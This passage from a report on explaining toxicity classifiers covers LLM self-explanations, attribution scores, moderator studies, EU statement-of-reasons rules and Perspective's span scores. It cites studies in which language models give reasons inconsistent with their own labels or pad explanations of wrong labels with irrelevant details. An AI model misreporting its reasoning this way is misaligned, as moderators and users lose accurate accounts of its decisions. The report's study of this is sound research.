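The explanation points to the phrase "like you", but both sentences contain it. They differ only in the group named, so the group must have changed the label. The model may treat "women like you" as a remark about one person, in which case the explanation is incomplete rather than false. Either way, a moderator reading it would not learn that the model would have labelled the sentence hate speech if it had named another group. A search for set phrases in the explanations found the same contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 had missed the version about women.

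Longer explanations are harder to test because they contain reasons that don't correspond to particular words. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore left the comment unchanged and questioned the models about their reasons. After a "toxic" label, they presented each reason alone and asked whether it was enough. After a "non-toxic" label, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest needed support. They tested three Llama models and Ministral 8B on five toxicity datasets, and found that the models gave plausible reasons but often answered the follow-up questions in ways that were inconsistent with them.

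This tests consistency, and its standard is debatable. At a threshold of 0.8, the toy classifier flags "You stupid idiot" only because it contains both insults, so a model that worked the same way should answer that "idiot" alone is not enough. A model could also consistently defend reasons that had no effect on the label. This risk seems greatest when the label is wrong. *Explain the Flag* (2026) evaluated explanations from Claude and Llama-based systems and found that explanations of misclassified texts tended to include extra, sometimes irrelevant, details that justified the label.

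### Scoring the words of a prompted classifier

Nobody has to rely on a language model's own account if its probabilities are available. A safety filter such as Llama Guard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and the network computes a logit for each. Considering only these two answers, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

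The difference between the logits works like the single logit of an ordinary toxicity classifier, so all the attribution methods apply. Gradients require access to the weights, while leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP need only $p$. For example, Doi and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores for sentiment, and the fairness study by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that gradient norms predicted how Qwen3-4B reacted to a change of group.

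Models that write out their reasoning before the label are harder to test. If the reasoning is kept fixed while words are removed from the comment, it will still mention the missing words. Letting the model reason again about each altered copy avoids this, but the label may then change by chance.

One solution is to run every copy many times and count the results. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) does this for a related question, which words in a prompt make a model *write* something toxic. The language model OLMo continued "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" with toxic text in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "forcing" reduced this to 1, but masking "for" reduced it to 0 and masking "a" to 4. Since masking even "a" had a large effect, the method may be detecting damage to the sentence as much as the importance of a word. It also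 takes many runs. At 100 runs per copy, leave-one-out on a 20-word comment would take 2,100, including those for the unmasked comment.

### When the cause is in the policy

A prompted classifier reads more than the comment. Its prompt may contain a written policy $\pi$, and the output $f(\pi, x)$ depends on both. Scoring only the words of the comment treats the policy as fixed, but software can remove a sentence $j$ of the policy just as it removes a word:

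$$s_j = f(\pi, x) - f(\pi_{-j}, x)$$

Suppose the toy classifier gives each insult a weight of 4 if its policy contains the sentence "Insults are not allowed", and a weight of 1 otherwise. Removing that sentence lowers the probability for "You stupid idiot" from 0.993 to 0.269, so the sentence scores 0.724, while each insult scores 0.262. Both results are correct, but the sentence would score highly for almost every insulting comment, so it explains the rule and not what this commenter did wrong. It therefore makes sense to report scores for the policy and the comment separately. If all scores in a prompt were rescaled to sum to 1, a long policy could also take up so much of the total that no word in the comment passed the threshold.

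Wang and Song ran the templates again with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women narrowed only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. For immigrants, whom the definition does not mention, the gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition".

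This self-explanation has better support than the one about women, because the label changed when the researchers added the definition. Highlighting words could not have conveyed it, because the comment was unchanged and the stated cause was an omission from the policy. Confirming the cause would require adding immigration status to the definition and checking whether the 13 labels changed back. This definition was short, but in a policy of several pages, more than one clause may cover the same comment, and removing only one of them might not change the label.

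## Whether highlighted words help moderators and users

Highlighted words could help moderators decide what to do with a comment and help commenters understand why a platform removed their comment. Researchers have measured moderators' accuracy, speed, trust and over-reliance (following a classifier when it is wrong). Highlights can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Catching the classifier's mistakes

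*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested whether highlights help people notice when a toxicity classifier is wrong. Fifty-four crowd workers judged each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 people each guessed, for 48 of the comments, what share of those workers had found the comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

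The team used its 2018 classifier, the split model with an adversary, which it had built to find every personal attack. Full highlights showed everything the model selected, and partial highlights showed only the passage that best supported its prediction. Keyword highlights marked words with high weights in a separate logistic regression, so they did not explain the prediction on the screen.

The researchers deliberately picked many comments that the classifier got wrong. It put only 37.5% of the selected comments in the right quarter, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. If the classifier had been more accurate on the selected comments, anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores, even if they hadn't learned to spot its mistakes.

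Each row of the table gives the results for 80 people. The paper's "false negatives" and "false positives" are presumably guesses that were too low and too high, since they and the correct guesses add up to 100%.

| What people saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Agreed with classifier | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.75 |
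| Prediction, no highlights | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.88 |

Seeing the classifier's prediction made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights had no detectable effect on agreement or accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit, but measured accuracy was a tenth of a point lower with highlights.

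Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of guesses that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3%. Carton and colleagues think people gave less thought to the unmarked text, which sometimes contained toxicity too. Comments with no marks may have been the most misleading, because the model marks little or nothing when it considers a comment harmless. Highlights also tended to make people more critical of "toxic" predictions and less critical of "non-toxic" ones, which is a concern for moderation teams that worry most about missed abuse.

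The keyword highlights did about as well as the full ones, although they came from a different model. This fits the earlier point that a moderator who only wants help finding the bad sentence does not need a faithful rationale. But the classifier labeled about half of the comments non-toxic, and those had few highlights in any version, which made a difference harder to detect.

The participants were also untrained, saw each comment without the conversation around it, and predicted other people's opinions instead of applying a platform's rules.

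### Professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 without help, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with parts of the post tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three conditions varied, and no moderator saw the same post twice.

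The general description of the rule made no difference to speed. Tagged spans saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen did not change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all received the tagged posts first, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

Accuracy did not change significantly, including on two groups of posts that test for over-reliance: harmless posts presented as violations, and hateful posts with wrong explanations. Each group made up 10% of the posts. This is encouraging because Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowd workers to change their minds about hate speech. Professionals who know the policy by heart are probably harder to mislead. But accuracy is an unreliable measure here, because the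 "correct" answers came from crowd workers and the moderators may have known better.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags to the other two formats, and 60% said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8% for the general descriptions.

These results do not transfer directly to extracted rationales. The researchers used explanations written by people because the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 of only 53%, and they wanted to know how useful good explanations could be. They also edited the deliberately wrong explanations to avoid trivial errors. The tags state how each span relates to the policy, whereas a moderator who sees only a red mark on "parasites" has to work that out, so highlighting may save less time.

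Some posts are hard to judge because it is unclear how their words relate to the policy. *BiasX* (2023) tested written explanations of the stereotype that a post implies, with more than 450 participants. One group got no explanation, one saw only which group the post targeted, one read explanations by experts, and one read explanations by GPT-3.5. The written explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts, which often have no obvious word to highlight. But when GPT-3.5 missed the veiled bias, its explanation could be unhelpful or even counterproductive.

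### How a plausible highlight can win agreement

Suppose the toy classifier flags "My brother called me an idiot" with a probability of 0.731, and "idiot" is highlighted. The highlight is perfectly faithful, because no other word raised the score, and plausible, because "idiot" is an insult. The decision is still wrong, because the writer is reporting an insult. "My brother called me" shows this, but those words aren't highlighted because the classifier ignores them. A moderator in a hurry therefore sees a reason to agree with the decision, with nothing drawing attention to the words that show it is wrong.

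*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of a harmful-content classifier, found that in harmless comments the classifier had flagged, SHAP sometimes gave high scores to single swear words or political terms that were not toxic in context. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about a politician looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses".

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured how highlights affect people's decisions. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's predictions beside them, so the researchers could see who changed an answer. Some participants saw four highlighted words that had influenced the classifier, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights.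 The three classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of test tweets. The third was usually wrong because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

To check the faithful highlights, the researchers gave each classifier only the four marked words. Each classifier repeated its original decision in at least 97% of cases, compared with 72% to 77% when given random words.

The table shows the results for the two more accurate classifiers. The last three columns give each kind of changed answer as a share of the cases where it was possible.

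| Classifier and highlights | Self-reported trust | Switched to a wrong prediction | Switched to a right prediction | Switched away from a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| 97%, random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% | 0% |
| 97%, none | 3.0 | 6% | 26% | 0% |
| 76%, faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 27% | 9% |
| 76%, random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| 76%, none | 2.6 | 11% | 33% | 5% |

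With the best classifier, people who saw faithful highlights abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong prediction six times as often as people who saw no highlights. But they reported less trust, so a questionnaire alone would have missed their over-reliance.

But the 36% figure is fragile, because it probably represents a dozen people at most. Each group had roughly 30 people, and the best classifier was wrong on only about one tweet in each set of 15. With the 76% classifier, faithful highlights made almost no difference to this kind of error. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable.

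*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), a study of image classifiers, provides some support. In one ambiguous picture, the classifier's label was "lemon" but the official label was "pot pie". People rated wrong labels on such pictures as slightly more correct when the explanation also highlighted a feature, such as the lemon's pulp (3.04 instead of 2.83). The researchers singled out these pictures only after seeing the data, so this evidence is weak too.

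Overall, the 2020 experiment shows fairly clearly that a visible prediction pulls people towards it. The evidence that highlights pull them further is mixed.

### Odd-looking highlights

Faithful highlights can also look wrong to users, which seems to lower their trust. With the 97% classifier, faithful and random highlights both lowered self-reported trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do, and that words chosen for their statistical association with a label disappoint them. With the 76% classifier, faithful highlights left trust unchanged, while random ones lowered it from 2.6 to 2.2.

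Lower trust in a classifier can be useful. Random highlights from the 76% classifier made people more sceptical of its predictions in general. They accepted fewer of its right predictions than people who saw no highlights, but they also overruled more of its wrong ones.

Whether a moderator should doubt a decision because of an odd highlight depends on why the highlight looks odd. As with identity words, the classifier may have a real fault, or the attribution method may have picked the wrong word. To find out, the moderator would have to change the word and run the classifier again. The classifier can also be right for a poor reason. If it flags a hateful post and the highlight falls on "ought", a moderator who overrules the decision makes a mistake.

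None of these experiments properly tests the most worrying case, a highlight that looks sensible but does not reflect the classifier's decision. Papenmeier and colleagues used random words as their unfaithful highlights and left plausible ones to future research. The keyword highlights of 2020 come closest to this case, and people treated them much like the real ones.

### Saving time on long comments

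Highlights may be worth having even if they never improve accuracy. In the 2020 experiment, a prediction alone slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Full highlights made people 16% faster than a prediction alone, but barely faster than no help at all. A platform that already shows its moderators a toxicity score could therefore save them time by adding highlights.

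The gain should be larger on long comments. *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models* (Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built on this idea for a Slovak news site with more than 20 million comments. One network sorts comments by how likely they are to be inappropriate. Another, the split model of Lei and colleagues, selects the words to highlight. It learned from the moderators' past decisions.

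Švec and colleagues tested the highlights by marking the inappropriate words in 100 comments themselves. When their best models selected 10% to 15% of the text, nearly 90% of the selected words were ones the researchers had marked. The comments averaged 36 words, so the models selected about four or five words in each. The selected words came in runs of 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for a gradient method, which should make the highlights easier to read. The researchers cared less about recall, because one bad passage is usually enough to block a comment.

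That argument works only for comments the moderator ends up blocking. To approve a comment, the moderator has to read all of it. Let $t$ be the time it takes to check the highlight, $T$ the time to read the whole comment, and $v$ the share of comments that the moderator can block from the highlight alone. The average time per comment is then

$$t + (1 - v)\,T$$

which is less than $T$ only if $t < vT$. With two seconds for the highlight and ten for the comment, the average is four seconds if $v$ is 0.8, but eleven if $v$ is 0.1. Highlights should therefore save most time in a queue that a classifier has already filtered, as in the Slovak system. Blocking from the highlight alone would also remove "My brother called me an idiot", so some of the time saved comes at the price of mistakes.

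Švec and colleagues believed their method would speed up moderation significantly, but they had not timed any moderators, and their user study was still under way. The Snapchat analysis adjusted for post length but did not test whether tags saved more time on long posts. The idea that highlighting helps with long comments is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning than on measurements.

### What a platform must tell the commenter

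People whose posts are removed instead need to understand the decision well enough to contest it. In the EU, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a statement of reasons. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that the duty applies to every hosting service, including very small ones. It covers removing or demoting posts and suspending payments, services or accounts, whether the platform bases its decision on the law or on its own terms.

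The requirement does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content such as spam, orders from national authorities (which have their own rules), or users whose electronic contact details the service does not have. An automated system may write the statement.

The table compares the main required contents with what a set of marked words would supply.

| Required content | What marked words supply |
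|---|---|
| The type of restriction | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Some of them, if the decision relied on these words |
| Any use of automated means | Nothing |
| The law or rule the post broke, and why | The passage at issue, but neither the rule nor the reason |
| How to appeal | Nothing |

Highlighting words would therefore fall well short of what Article 17 requires if done alone. Adding highlights to a complete statement would probably exceed the minimum, because none of the required items concerns particular words within a post.

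Some posts arguably need highlighted words anyway. The statement of reasons has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and it must let the user make effective use of the right to appeal. The author of a 500-word post who learns only that it broke a rule against insults may not know what to contest. In a complaint against Facebook, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argued that users must be able to understand the key facts behind a decision. This is a campaign group's reading, and it would require platforms to identify the restricted content, which could mean the post as a whole rather than particular words.

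The phrase "relied on" matters for faithfulness. If a classifier removed the post by itself, a statement that names words it did not use arguably misstates the facts. If a moderator made the decision, the classifier's rationale explains only why the post reached the moderator. The platform must still disclose the classifier's part, because the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also covers content that automated means only detected. Even a faithful rationale doesn't explain why the post broke the rule. That explanation has to connect the words to the policy, as the tags in the Snapchat study did.

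A platform can also show users the highlighted words before they post. *DeMod* (2024) describes a tool that checks a draft, displays the toxic keywords and suggests a rewording, but leaves the decision to the user. However, detailed highlights may help people evade a filter, so platforms have a reason to show commenters less than they show moderators.

### What Perspective returns

Perspective offers a limited form of highlighting. According to Google's technical specification, a client can request span annotations. If the model supports them, the response includes scores for parts of the comment, with their start and end positions. In practice these parts have been sentences, not words.

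A sentence's score also doesn't show how much the sentence contributed to the overall result, at least if the model rates each sentence separately, so it is not an attribution score. The toy classifier gives "You idiot. That was stupid." a probability of 0.993 and each sentence alone 0.731, but removing either sentence lowers the probability by only 0.262. The sentence scores would still help a moderator find the bad parts of a long comment.

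Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, which Jigsaw attributes partly to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February, and it offers no direct help with migration. Platforms that used Perspective's sentence scores will need a replacement that provides them, or will have to compute their own from whichever classifier they adopt.
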